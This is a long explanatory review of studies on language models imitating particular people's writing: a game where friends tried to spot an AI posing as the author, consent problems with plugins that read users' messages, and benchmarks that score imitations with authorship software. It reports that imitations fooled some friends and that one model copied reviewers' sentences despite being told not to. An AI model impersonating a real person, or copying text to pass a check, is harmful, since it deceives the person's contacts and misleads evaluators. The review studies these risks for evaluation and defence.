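The autobiography supplied core facts about the person that rarely appear in chats. Callum's friends already know where he grew up, for example, so he has no reason to text them about it. The style profile helped the model interpret what it retrieved. The author writes "ok2", which is Indonesian slang, and the model rendered it as a typo until the profile explained it. The personality scores seemed the least useful, and mainly counteracted the model's default politeness.

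In early versions, the model's tone depended on which messages it was given. With only his WhatsApp messages, which were to family, it was polite and reserved, and with only his Tinder messages, it flirted aggressively. Both versions drew on his real messages, but neither would have sounded right to a friend. The final system searched all the platforms together, but it wasn't instructed to write as he would to a particular friend. This is a general problem for imitations because people write differently to different recipients. Callum, for example, presumably doesn't write to his ward manager the way he writes to Dee.

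The system also imitated human timing. It waited at least ten seconds before replying and displayed the text at a typing speed of 40 words a minute, for a total delay of about 25 seconds. The human players' median delay was 26 seconds.

The researchers tested only the complete system, so nobody can say how much each of these parts contributed. They concede that a version with only a prompt might have done nearly as well. Nobody can rerun the experiment, because the researchers destroyed the processed archive to protect privacy and Google has retired that version of Gemini.

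### Seven out of ten and thirteen out of twenty

Ten pairs of the author's friends took part. All were men who had known him for 2 to 13 years. The researchers didn't tell them that any player was a machine until the end. In the first round, the model took the author's place, one friend impersonated him and the other was the interrogator. The second round had only human players, to keep up the deception. In the third, each friend was the interrogator in a separate game, with the author and the model as the other players.

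| Game | Interrogator's choice | Share | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-human baseline | Real friend over another friend | 17 of 30 | 39–73% | 0.58 |
| First round | Model over a friend | 7 of 10 | 40–89% | 0.34 |
| Third round | Author over the model | 13 of 20 | 43–82% | 0.26 |

The p-value for the first round comes from an exact binomial test, which is short enough to do by hand. If ten interrogators each toss a coin, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of choices. The model gets exactly seven votes in 120 of them, eight in 45, nine in 10 and all ten in one. That makes 176 sequences with at least seven votes for the model. Another 176 are at least as lopsided in the friend's favour, so

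p = (176 + 176) / 1,024 = 0.34

Ten coin tosses would produce a split of 7 to 3 or wider about a third of the time. The model needed at least nine of the ten votes for a significant result at the usual 5% level, since eight gives p = 0.11.

The third round had twice as many games, but still far too few. Suppose friends really do pick the author over the model 65% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, the number of independent rounds has to be about

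n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5))² ≈ 85

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Few people have 85 friends who know how they text, and each friend would have to be new to the system. A more practical design would imitate several people, with ten or twenty friends judging each one. This would also show whether the method works for anyone other than the man who built it, chose the data and recruited his own friends as judges.

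### Better than a friend, or as good as the original

Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse: that the model beats a human impersonator, that it beats the target person, and that nobody can tell the model from the target person.

Even a significant win in the first round would have established only the first claim. Neither player was the author, so the interrogators were choosing the better of two imitations, and the model could have won with a mediocre one if the friend's was worse. The friend impersonating the author also believed that the other player was the real author, and may have copied the model's style.

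The interrogators chose the model over the author, whom it was imitating, in only 7 of 20 rounds. To win a round, the model had to seem more like the author than he did himself. This could happen if he was tired or distracted, because he may then write unlike himself while the model keeps producing his best-known habits.

If the model were indistinguishable from him, interrogators would choose it about half the time, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they would. The confidence interval is consistent with friends recognising the author in 82% of rounds, and also with friends picking the model slightly more often than him. Narrowing the interval to between 40% and 60% would take about 96 rounds, even if the choices split evenly.

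The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for larger studies, that a friend is less convincing than the model, and the model less convincing than the author. But in another comparison of their figures, humans did better than the model. Against the real target person, human impersonators in the baseline won 13 of 30 rounds (43%), while the model won 35%. This comparison doesn't show that friends are better either, because the people and conditions differed and the gap is well within sampling error. A fairer test would have friends and the model take turns impersonating the author against the author himself.

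The third round may also have favored the model. The author had to keep up two chats at once, while a separate copy of the model handled each chat. His friends had also read the model's messages in the first round believing they were his, which could have made its quirks seem familiar. But it could also have helped them spot those quirks.

Six of the 20 friends said they had suspected that a player might be an AI when the researchers asked them afterwards. There is no comparable figure for chats with only human players. In IMPersona, judges mistook the real person for a machine in about three chats out of ten, but those judges knew that machines were taking part.

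### How the model gave itself away

The model's main stylistic fault was exaggeration. One friend complained about "the overuse of emojis", and another kept seeing a laughing emoji followed by a sweating one. A third noticed that "Yo bruh" appeared three times in the same format. The model also wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, but the author tends to save it for the end.

These were recognisably his habits, used too often or at the wrong moment. A similar imitation of Callum would put a word in capitals in every message, but "BOATS" stands out because he doesn't usually write in capitals. TwinVoice's labels wouldn't capture this mistake, since none of them covers how often a person uses a phrase. Still, five of the seven friends who chose the model over the author said they had relied on writing style, so the exaggeration didn't deter everyone.

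The model was also too agreeable. When one friend called the other players incompetent, it didn't object, and he thought the author would have. Another friend thought it sounded like the author but was less proactive. Several complained that it repeated what people had already said, gave vague answers, or replied to everything at once in a "big wrap-up paragraph".

The model seldom invented facts about the author's life, but it rarely used the real ones. One friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The model could see the same exchange but didn't use it. In another game the model brought up the Temple of Dendur, an exhibit in a New York museum, but the interrogator didn't know whether the author had ever been to New York.

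Some of these faults may come from the prompt. The researchers told the model to stay on topic, which they think discouraged disagreement. They also told it not to invent biographical facts, because one wrong detail could compromise the imitation. The safest way to follow that instruction is to avoid mentioning the person's past.

The exaggerated style may have a similar cause. The published prompt requires the model to follow the style profile, and the sample profile lists a typical word but not how often the person uses it. A model told to use a list of someone's catchphrases will probably use them too often. The retrieved messages could have corrected this, but only if the model worked out the frequencies from them.

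The published prompt also identifies the other players only by their aliases, so the model, unlike the author, didn't know which friend it was talking to. The researchers had also replaced the names in the archive with codes, so even if the search had found messages about New Orleans, the model could not have matched them to the friend in the chat. The prompt can't explain every failure, however, because friends noticed the model repeating its own messages even though the researchers had explicitly forbidden it.

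### The other people in the archive

Replacing the names was a privacy measure. The author's archive includes about 265,000 messages from 2,949 other people, who never explicitly agreed to this use of them. An ethics board reviewed the study. Only the author read the original messages, and he removed sensitive conversations by hand. Only the processed text went to Google's servers. During the games, a facilitator watched for leaks of other people's information and saw none.

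These precautions reduce the harm to the author's correspondents, but they do not replace consent. They also limit the imitation, because the part of Callum's history that would best convince Dee is shared memories, which involve other people too. Preparing the archive was also hard on the author, who had to reread messages from former partners and from friends who had died.

European data protection law has a household exemption for people who handle their own correspondence privately, but Wellyanto and colleagues point out that falling outside the law's scope is not the same as having permission. They rely instead on Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity, under which information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Someone who texts a friend in private has agreed to let the friend read the message, but not to let a company's model process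 it ten years later.

The same issue reached many more people on August 20, 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that connects ChatGPT to Apple's Messages app on a Mac. It can search a user's old conversations, summarise them, and draft and send replies. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) lists a similar extension for Claude, added in March. Both tools are assistants rather than imitations, but they can read the kind of archive that developers use to build imitations.

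Much of the criticism concerned the user's contacts. The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, that none of his contacts would know he had let a third party into the app. He compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought the word "a little too strong", since the user has to install the plugin and grant it access, but agreed that it carries significant risk. Apple's encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, but the plugin reads them after they arrive.

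People could always share private messages by screenshot, but the plugin lets a model search years of them at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* notes that one member of a group chat can expose the whole thread. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* adds that people can't always know whether someone they are talking to has done this.

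OpenAI responds that the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when responding to a request and doesn't build an index of them. That addresses the fear of wholesale copying, but the other people in the chat still have no say. Proton, which sells a competing assistant, warns that OpenAI may train its models on messages ChatGPT reads, depending on the user's plan and settings, and recommends asking contacts for permission first.

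Wellyanto and colleagues would put the controls in the messaging platform, which could notify the other person, let them refuse for a particular conversation and let them withdraw access later. But OpenAI's plugin reads a copy of the messages on the user's disk, and according to The Next Web, Apple has no obvious way to block this without also breaking legitimate software. A new consent system also could not easily reach people who sent messages ten years ago and have since lost touch.

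### Imitation without permission

The correspondents' consent is separate from the target person's. The author agreed to his own imitation, but Dee's phone holds every message Callum has sent her, and she could give them to a model without asking him. Wellyanto and colleagues warn that a motivated individual could build a similar system for phishing or identity theft, because theirs needed no training or special hardware. The target person provided the personality test and the autobiography, so an unauthorised copy would probably be based on less information about him.

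A model might not need to know much about a person to impersonate them in everyday conversation. The interrogators in the game were looking for an impostor, whereas people usually assume that a message comes from whoever it appears to come from. The researchers suggest that the oddities that gave their model away to close friends may naturally limit secret impersonation. But this is little protection, because 14 of the 20 friends didn't suspect a machine even in a game about impostors, and a better prompt might remove some of the oddities.

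They recommend that developers generally disclose when an AI is writing, and that an authorised imitation get its owner's explicit approval before high-stakes actions such as financial commitments. But approval steps can fail: The Next Web reports that OpenAI acknowledges certain tasks can disable its plugin's prompt for approving a message. For unauthorised imitations, the researchers propose a procedure like copyright takedowns, which would let people demand the removal of a copy of themselves. Callum could use this procedure only once he knew that the copy existed, and by then the copy might already have written to his friends.

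## Authorship software as the judge: everyday writers and PersonalBench

The Personal Imitation Game would have needed about 85 friends to settle one comparison. A program that estimates who wrote a text can judge tens of thousands of imitations, and forensic linguists already use such programs on disputed messages. By this standard, models that see only a few examples of a person's writing imitate it poorly, especially when it is informal. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, August 2026) reported that imitations of bloggers resembled the bloggers' real posts less than a random stranger's posts did. It is less clear how much of that gap comes from failing to imitate the person and how much comes from the way the software scores any machine-written text.

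### How a program recognises a writer

*Authorship attribution* picks the author of a text from a list of candidates. *Authorship verification* decides whether two texts have the same author. Given the message "9?? im on nights. also BOATS. no", an attribution program might have to pick Callum out of fifty nurses. A verification program would compare the message with his earlier ones and decide whether he wrote it. Verification is closer to Dee's problem, since an impostor could be anybody.

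Traditional programs count *stylometric features*, which are measurable habits of writing. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which hold sentences together whatever the subject, are among the most useful. Haining Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, updated September 2026) describes an experiment in which eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts on set topics. In 81.5% of cases, the frequencies of 60 function words correctly showed which of two students had written a text. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, accuracy rose to 88.1%.

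Sentence length is easy to measure but less dependable. In one study from the same survey, which compared two Greek journalists, the one who wrote longer sentences about culture wrote shorter ones about politics. The frequencies of four out of ten common function words also varied with the topic.

LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) learns its own features. Its developers trained a neural network on millions of Reddit posts to turn texts into vectors that are closer together when the same user wrote them. A tester can combine several texts by one person into a single vector and measure its cosine similarity to another person's. The method also works for people who weren't in the training data.

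*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark of style software, tested LUAR and GPT-5.2 on a small task, finding other texts by the same author. LUAR ranked a correct text first 83% of the time and GPT-5.2 59%. But when the task included a decoy on the same topic in a different style, LUAR was right only about 11% of the time, so it seems to identify authors partly by topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that it may be impossible to separate style from topic completely.

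### Why the model gets a neutral summary

Because topic affects these scores, testers try to control what the imitation is about. They take a real text that the imitating model hasn't seen, have another model summarise it, and ask the imitating model to write a new text from the summary. For Callum's reply to Dee, the summary might be "The writer declines an invitation because of work and a dislike of boats." The imitating model no longer has to draw on the bad crossing, so the test measures only how it writes.

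The summary must not contain the person's own phrasing. When Sawant instead used the first sentence of each real post as the prompt, a model judge classified 50% of the resulting texts as possibly by the blogger, although the model that wrote them had no other information about that person. With neutral summaries, the figure was 22%. The leaked phrasing also reversed the apparent effect of adding five examples of the blogger's writing, which seemed to make the imitations worse when the prompt was a first sentence but better when it was a summary.

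Even a perfectly neutral summary conveys the topic, as it should. This is a problem when the program judging the imitation also relies on topic.

### Four hundred everyday writers

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, September 2025) tested imitations of 400 people: 150 employees of the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 Reuters journalists. Six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each wrote about 40,000 texts. For each text, the model received a summary and five of the person's other texts in the same genre, with no fine-tuning.

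Four evaluators judged the results, and the researchers first checked them on human writing:

- An attribution program put the right author among its top five candidates for 80% to 96% of texts, depending on the genre.
- A verification program was right about 88% to 91% of pairs.
- A style profile, built from counted features, matched texts to the right author 69% to 82% of the time.
- GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, classified at least 99% of the texts as human.

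The table shows how Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators, did with no examples of the person's writing and with five.

| Genre | Author in top five, no examples | Author in top five, five examples | Verified as same author, no examples | Verified as same author, five examples | Passed as human, no examples | Passed as human, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 94% | 97% | 0% | 20% |
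| Email | 29% | 60% | 86% | 96% | 2% | 54% |
| Reddit | 19% | 36% | 53% | 66% | 1% | 21% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 10% | 21% | 1% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured genres such as news and email, but struggle with blogs and forums. The finding about blogs and forums is well supported, but the one about structured genres is doubtful, at least for news. The verification program accepted 94% of the articles by a model that had never seen the journalist's writing and so couldn't have been imitating it.

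Topic probably explains this, because Reuters journalists cover fixed beats and an article's subject is therefore a strong clue to its author. Haining Wang cites an experiment on the same collection in which attribution stayed just as accurate after a model heavily rewrote the articles. The summaries add to the problem because the verification program compares each imitation with the article that the summary describes.

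For emails, verification was again high without any examples, but attribution rose from 29% to 60% with examples, so the model did pick up something about each writer. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) reports a weaker result for GPT-4o's imitations of Enron emails. Six established verification methods mostly rejected them, though with less confidence than they rejected imitated text messages and tweets.

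Wang and colleagues gave the models between two and ten examples, and the scores barely changed. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. Averaged over three models, the attribution program's success fell from 69% to 36% on emails and from 44% to 22% on blogs. The researchers suspect that examples on one topic show too little of a person's range. Chat imitations that use retrieval may have the same problem, because retrieval also selects passages by topic. For example, Callum's messages about boats may all come from the week of the bad crossing, when he was in an unusually foul mood.

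The evaluators also gave conflicting results. In the same follow-up tests, the verification program accepted only 19% of the imitated blog posts, while the style profiles matched 83% to the right blogger, about the same as for real posts. Both results can be correct, because the profile test only checks whether a text is closer to the target person's profile than to other people's, and a text can pass while being far from all of them. Real texts were closer to their authors' profiles than the imitations were.

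### Less alike than two strangers

Sawant found a similar pattern with LUAR. The 50 bloggers in PersonalBench come from the same public collection as those in *Catch Me If You Can?*, so the two sets of blog results aren't fully independent. Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote five posts per blogger with each of four prompting methods, 1,000 in total.

The control method gave the model only the summary. The second added five of the blogger's posts and an instruction to match their style. In the third, the model wrote a style profile from up to ten posts, then wrote the new post from the profile without seeing the originals. The fourth gave the model posts by the blogger, posts by three other people as styles to avoid, and figures for sentence length, vocabulary and function words.

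The table compares the results with real posts by the same blogger and by a different one. The two real-post scores for function words come from an earlier paper on the same data, Sawant's *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026).

| Source of the text | LUAR similarity | Share of style traits present | Judged to be the same author | Function-word similarity |
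|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Five examples | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Style profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Contrast with others | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| A different blogger | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |
| The same blogger | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |

A LUAR score of 0.508 is hard to interpret without the comparisons in the last two rows. Two sets of five posts had an average similarity of 0.756 when the same blogger wrote both, and 0.626 when different bloggers did. All four methods scored well below both figures. The best method beat the control by 0.024, which is 9% of the gap between the control's score and the same-blogger score. That gain is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are independent, although comparing them blogger by blogger would be a more sensitive test.

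The gap also depends on how much text LUAR is given. For single posts, the imitations scored between 0.345 and 0.368, and strangers scored 0.398. Combining five posts evens out chance variation between them and leaves the habits they share, which for the imitations probably include the model's own.

The evidence doesn't fully support Sawant's conclusion that better prompts can't remove a model's own style. When GLM-4 32B, another open model, imitated ten of the bloggers, its scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.576 depending on the method. All were still below 0.626, but the choice of prompt made a considerable difference for this model.

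### Imitations that differ from one another

Although none of the imitations came close to the real bloggers, LUAR could usually identify which ones had the same target. Sawant measures this with the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a random pair of texts by the same author has a higher similarity than a random pair by different authors. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program 1. For real blog posts, LUAR's AUC was 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 with sets of five.

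For pairs of imitations, where "same author" means the same target, the AUC was 0.918. Imitations of the same blogger averaged 0.932 in similarity, and imitations of different bloggers 0.858. The software could usually tell the targets apart, but the imitations all shared the model's style. When Sawant compared the imitations with real posts, the AUC fell to 0.632, meaning that an imitation was closer to its target than to some other blogger only 63% of the time.

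Sawant takes the 0.918 as evidence that the prompts do change the model's style for each blogger, but topic could explain much of it. All the imitations of one blogger are based on summaries of that blogger's posts, and each method produced only five texts per blogger. If Sawant compared full sets of five, any two sets for the same blogger covered the same five topics, even though they came from different methods.

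The control's results also suggest this. It had no information about anyone's style, but its texts scored 0.484 against the right blogger's posts, while imitations in general scored 0.459 against the wrong blogger's. A fairer test would calculate the AUC for the control alone, using different topics in each set. If it were still close to 0.918, the prompts would account for little of that result.

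### A judge with the same checklist

The "style traits" column comes from a model judge, GLM-4 32B. For each blogger, it read ten posts, picked five distinctive traits and turned them into yes-or-no questions. It then checked each imitation against those questions without seeing the blogger's posts again.

The style-profile method scored by far the highest, with 0.542 of the traits, or 2.7 out of five. The bloggers' own posts had only 0.427, or 2.1. An imitation can't resemble a person's writing more than that person's own writing does, so this measure must be flawed.

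Sawant attributes this to circular scoring. The judge and the model that writes the style profile each read someone's posts and list what stands out. The imitation follows the profile's list, and the judge scores it against a very similar one. Using different models for writing and judging, as Sawant did, doesn't solve this if both pick out the same features.

Callum's occasional capitals would probably be on both lists. The model in the Personal Imitation Game overused its target's habits. An imitation that did the same with Callum's capitals would get full marks for that trait, while most of his real messages would fail on it.

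The trait score has other faults. Posts by a different blogger scored 0.390, only slightly below the right blogger's own posts, so the trait questions don't identify a blogger very well. The judge also lists different traits when it repeats the task. The average overlap between lists implies that fewer than two of a blogger's five traits stay the same.

The judge also compared each imitation with a real post and answered whether the same person could have written both. This question separated real people better, with the judge answering yes for 30% of pairs by the same blogger and 7% of pairs by different ones. The contrast method got 36%, again above the real blogger, though that lead is within sampling error. The imitations may have had an unfair advantage here too, because they seem to have been on the same topic as the real post beside them, while two real posts by one blogger usually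 aren't. The judge was told to ignore topic, but the control still got 22%.

### Measures that disagree

Which method does best depends on the measure. The five examples do slightly better than the other methods on LUAR, the style profile does best on the trait score and function words, and the contrast method does best on the same-author question.

Across the 1,000 imitations, the measures were almost unrelated. The correlation was 0.013 between LUAR and the trait score, 0.026 between LUAR and function words, and 0.067 between the trait score and function words. Sawant concludes that they measure different things.

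Noise can also hide a real relationship, and these measures are noisy. The traits are unstable, LUAR is much less accurate on single posts, and the function-word scores for the same blogger and a different one are close together. The standard formula for the effect of noise is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where a reliability of 1 means no noise. If both reliabilities were as low as 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for LUAR and the trait score, which Sawant's earlier paper reports, ends at 0.075. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation unless the measures are extremely unreliable.

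Neither Sawant nor Wang and colleagues asked people to judge the imitations, so their results can't show which measure comes closest to a reader's impression. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In that study, 81 people edited machine-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until the drafts sounded like them. By LUAR's measure, the edited texts were still closer to the machine's style than to the participants' own. Yet the participants felt the edited texts represented their style as well as texts they had written alone. According to Haining Wang, the correlation between their impressions and LUAR similarity was only 0.244. People may be generous when judging a text they have just edited, and a friend might judge it more strictly.

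### The wrong person, or just a machine?

Scores far below a random stranger's suggest that LUAR is responding to something other than a failure to imitate the blogger, since a model that ignored the blogger completely might be expected to score about as well as a stranger. LUAR is probably responding to traits of machine-written text in general. Texts by Qwen had an average similarity of 0.753 to texts by GLM-4, almost the same as the similarity between two sets of posts by one human blogger.

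Zeng and Nini found more direct evidence. LUAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than it rejected real texts by other people. On email, its rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations. This means it can't have rejected more than about 59% of the other people's emails, which is poor for a verification program. GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than that of the people it imitated, who repeated their favourite words and phrases. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR may partly be detecting AI text. Researchers have used similar software for that purpose, as in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024).

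In the earlier paper, Sawant replies that if LUAR only detected machine-written text, it couldn't tell imitations of different bloggers apart. That is true, but something common to all machine-written text could still lower every score by a similar amount, while topic or style separates one imitation from another.

The format of the posts may lower the scores further, as Sawant acknowledges. The models had to write two or three paragraphs, whatever the blogger normally did. One real post was mostly a list of links to entries from a year earlier, while the imitation based on a style profile opened with "Cheers!!!" and then reflected on growth and change. A human writer with the same instructions might also have scored below 0.626. To find out, testers would need to have people write posts from the same summaries.

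Some other programs don't place imitations further from the target's writing than a stranger's. Two of the six methods that Zeng and Nini tested rejected imitations slightly less often than real texts by other people. One of the two, LambdaG, masks the content words and compares the grammar that remains. But all six seldom accepted an imitation as the target's work, which is a firmer result than the size of the gap in PersonalBench.

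### From blog posts to chat

Posts in PersonalBench average 207 words, and Wang and colleagues excluded blog posts, emails and Reddit texts under 100 words. Callum's messages rarely exceed eight words. Haining Wang cites a study which found that traditional methods needed at least about 5,000 words to attribute English novels reliably, which would be more than 600 of Callum's messages. Newer software needs less, but it would still have to judge an imitation of Callum over many messages at once, while Dee might notice it from a single reply.

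Zeng and Nini's text messages, from 46 people, are the closest of these materials to private chat. The six methods mostly rejected GPT-4o's imitations, and no prompting strategy was consistently better than the others. But Zeng and Nini had removed emojis and standardised stretched-out words such as "soooo", which are some of the most personal features of texting. GPT-4o also rewrote a string of unrelated messages in the target's style rather than replying to anyone.

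The models are another reason for caution, because stronger ones might follow examples more closely. Both generators in PersonalBench were mid-sized open models that Sawant ran in compressed form on a single Apple computer, and the models in the other two experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. None of these experiments used fine-tuning, which improved imitations considerably in IMPersona and the Individual Turing Test. Sawant expects that closing the gap will require fine-tuning, and PersonalBench's two reference scores would make this easy to check. Even a high score would need checking, because a model can also get one by copying the person's own phrases, a concern raised in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026).

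## When copying passes for style: six models imitate product reviewers

Copying a person's sentences is an easy way to fool authorship software, because those sentences already have the person's style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (November 2026), Harshit Gupta and Shunichi Ishihara of the Australian National University had six models imitate Amazon reviewers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did far better than the rest, as measured by LUAR, but it had also copied hundreds of sentences from the reviews in its prompt. Gupta and Ishihara used short prompts and no fine-tuning because they wanted to know what a wrongdoer with little technical skill could achieve. Thompson and Ishihara (2025) had already tried something similar in *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime*, with 50 reviewers and two older versions of ChatGPT, which repeatedly used the same small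 set of words.

### A hundred consistent reviewers

The reviews come from a public collection in which each text is about 700 words long and nobody reviews two products from the same category, so one person might review a toaster and a novel. This makes the collection useful for testing style, because topic is less likely to identify the author than in Reuters news, where a journalist's beat can reveal who wrote an article.

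Of the 2,144 people with at least six reviews, Gupta and Ishihara kept the 100 whose reviews were most alike according to LUAR. They took six typical reviews from each person and split them into two groups of three. A model received one group, about 2,100 words, and had to write a review of 600 to 900 words about a product from a category the group didn't cover.

The simple prompt told the model to learn the person's writing style and write a new review. The detailed prompt listed what to match (sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone) and told the model not to copy specific sentences or phrases. Combining 100 reviewers, two groups, two prompts and six models produced 2,400 imitations. The models were the latest available in January 2026, and their developers have since replaced them.

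### Setting the threshold

The researchers counted an imitation as a success if its cosine distance from the reviews in the prompt was below a threshold. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a smaller number means a closer match. To set the threshold, they took one pair of reviews by each of the 2,144 people and an equal number of pairs by different people, then looked for the distance that best separated the two sets. Over ten repetitions with new random pairs, the best threshold averaged 0.2648. Pairs by the same person had an average distance of 0.1967, and pairs by different people 0.3713.

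The threshold misclassifies some pairs of texts even when humans wrote both. The two averages are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If both sets of distances are roughly bell-shaped and equally spread out, about 17% of pairs by the same person lie above the threshold, and about 7% of pairs by different people lie below it. A model that ignored the target person but wrote like some other reviewer might therefore succeed about 7% of the time.

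The 100 reviewers would always pass as themselves, because the researchers selected only people whose reviews were all within the threshold of one another.

| Model | Average distance, simple prompt | Average distance, detailed prompt | Success rate, simple prompt | Success rate, detailed prompt | Success rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3052 | 0.2955 | 29% | 36% | 32.5% |
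| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3845 | 0.3695 | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.4470 | 0.5323 | 3% | 0% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.4484 | 0.4495 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.4661 | 0.4505 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.4874 | 0.4797 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Gemini was clearly closer to the target person than a random stranger would be. Claude was about as close as a stranger, and the other four models were further away, as the blogger imitations in PersonalBench were. Claude and those four also succeeded less often than the estimated 7% for strangers.

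The published overall mean for GPT 5.2 Pro is 0.4350, which can't be right because it is lower than both figures it averages. If those figures are correct, the mean is 0.4583, and the model drops from third place to fourth, behind GPT 5.2. The success rates are percentages of 100 reviews per prompt, although each model wrote 200, so the researchers may have combined the two reviews for each person.

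The detailed prompt made little difference, except that Grok's imitations got worse. Zeng and Nini, whose imitations also mostly failed authorship checks, tested a much more elaborate procedure with GPT-4o in March 2026. The model drew up three plans, voted on them, wrote five drafts and voted on those, but the results were no more reliable than those from a one-sentence instruction.

### Sentences from the prompt

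Gupta and Ishihara then compared every imitation, sentence by sentence, with the three reviews its model had seen. They counted exact matches and also calculated a score for partial ones, the *Jaccard* score, based on runs of three words:

score = runs that appear in both sentences / different runs in the two sentences together

One of Gemini's sentences was "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The real reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Gemini's sentence has ten words and therefore eight runs of three, from "convincing the developers" to "the hard part". The reviewer's has nine words and seven runs. Five runs appear in both:

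- to implement it
- implement it is
- it is the
- is the hard
- the hard part

That leaves three runs only in Gemini's sentence and two only in the reviewer's. There are ten different runs in total, so the score is 5/10, or 0.5. An exact copy would score 1.

For a human baseline, the researchers compared each person's first group of reviews with their second. The last column of the table averages the highest score for each reviewer across all 100 reviewers.

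| Source | Exact matches, simple / detailed prompt | Average highest score, simple / detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 / 690 | 0.917 / 0.902 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 / 47 | 0.288 / 0.280 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 / 2 | 0.218 / 0.089 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 13 / 1 | 0.294 / 0.095 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 / 17 | 0.226 / 0.269 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2 / 3 | 0.146 / 0.159 |
| The reviewers themselves | 58 | 0.330 |

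Gemini copied between three and four whole sentences per review, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". Another eight or nine matches per review were at least 70% identical. The instruction not to copy hardly changed this.

Copying probably produced Gemini's good scores. The more words its imitations shared with a person's own reviews, the closer LUAR placed the two (a correlation of about 0.4), while similarity in meaning made no significant difference. None of the other models showed this pattern. Deleting the copied sentences and measuring the rest would test this directly, but Gupta and Ishihara don't report doing so.

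Other experiments confirm that copying can produce a high LUAR score. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had small open models rewrite Reddit posts in another user's style. With a simple prompt, Llama-3.2-3B got a LUAR similarity of 0.849, while no other method scored above 0.665. But its output overlapped heavily with the target user's writing sample and lost most of the original post's meaning. Tran and colleagues greyed out the simple-prompt results in their table because those results reflect copying.

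An imitation of Callum could fail in the same way. If it answered Dee's question about the ferry by pasting in his old message about the bad crossing, the software would recognise his writing, but Dee would wonder why he was telling her about it again.

Fine-tuned models can copy a person's writing even when none of it is in the prompt, because they may have memorised it in training. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model trained on literary authors, one of which had an extra round of training on the original passages. Their style scores were almost the same, 54.1 and 55.1 out of 100, but the version with extra training scored 45.6 on BLEU against the authors' texts, compared with 27.4 for the other. The fine-tuned imitations in IMPersona and the Individual Turing Test should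 therefore be checked for copied messages, although an exact match doesn't prove copying, because people often repeat short texts such as "cant, working".

### Too much repetition and too little

People reuse their favourite phrases, whether they're reviewing a toaster or a novel. Gupta and Ishihara found that most of the models repeated the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did. An imitation can therefore fail by reusing too little of someone's writing as well as too much.

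This finding needs a correction because the human comparison had more chances for a match. For each person, it compared three reviews with three others, giving nine pairs. The comparison for each model and prompt matched two imitations with three reviews, giving six. Scaled to six pairs, the human baseline is about 39 exact matches instead of 58. DeepSeek, with 34 and 47 matches, was then close to the human level, as was Grok with the simple prompt. Claude and the two GPT models were still well below it.

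The finding is more solid for looser matches. The reviewers had 2,470 pairs of sentences that were 50% to 69% identical, or about 1,650 after the same correction. Every model except Gemini had 1,084 or fewer. The reviewers may repeat themselves more than most people, since the researchers selected them for consistency.

The detailed prompt made this kind of failure more likely by forbidding the models from reusing any specific phrase. A model that followed this rule when imitating Callum could never write "im on nights", although he probably writes it every month. Gupta and Ishihara suggest that low overlap may mean a model has learned a person's patterns without copying. But GPT 5.2, which copied least overall, never got below the threshold, so its low overlap is better evidence that it did not reproduce the person's habits.

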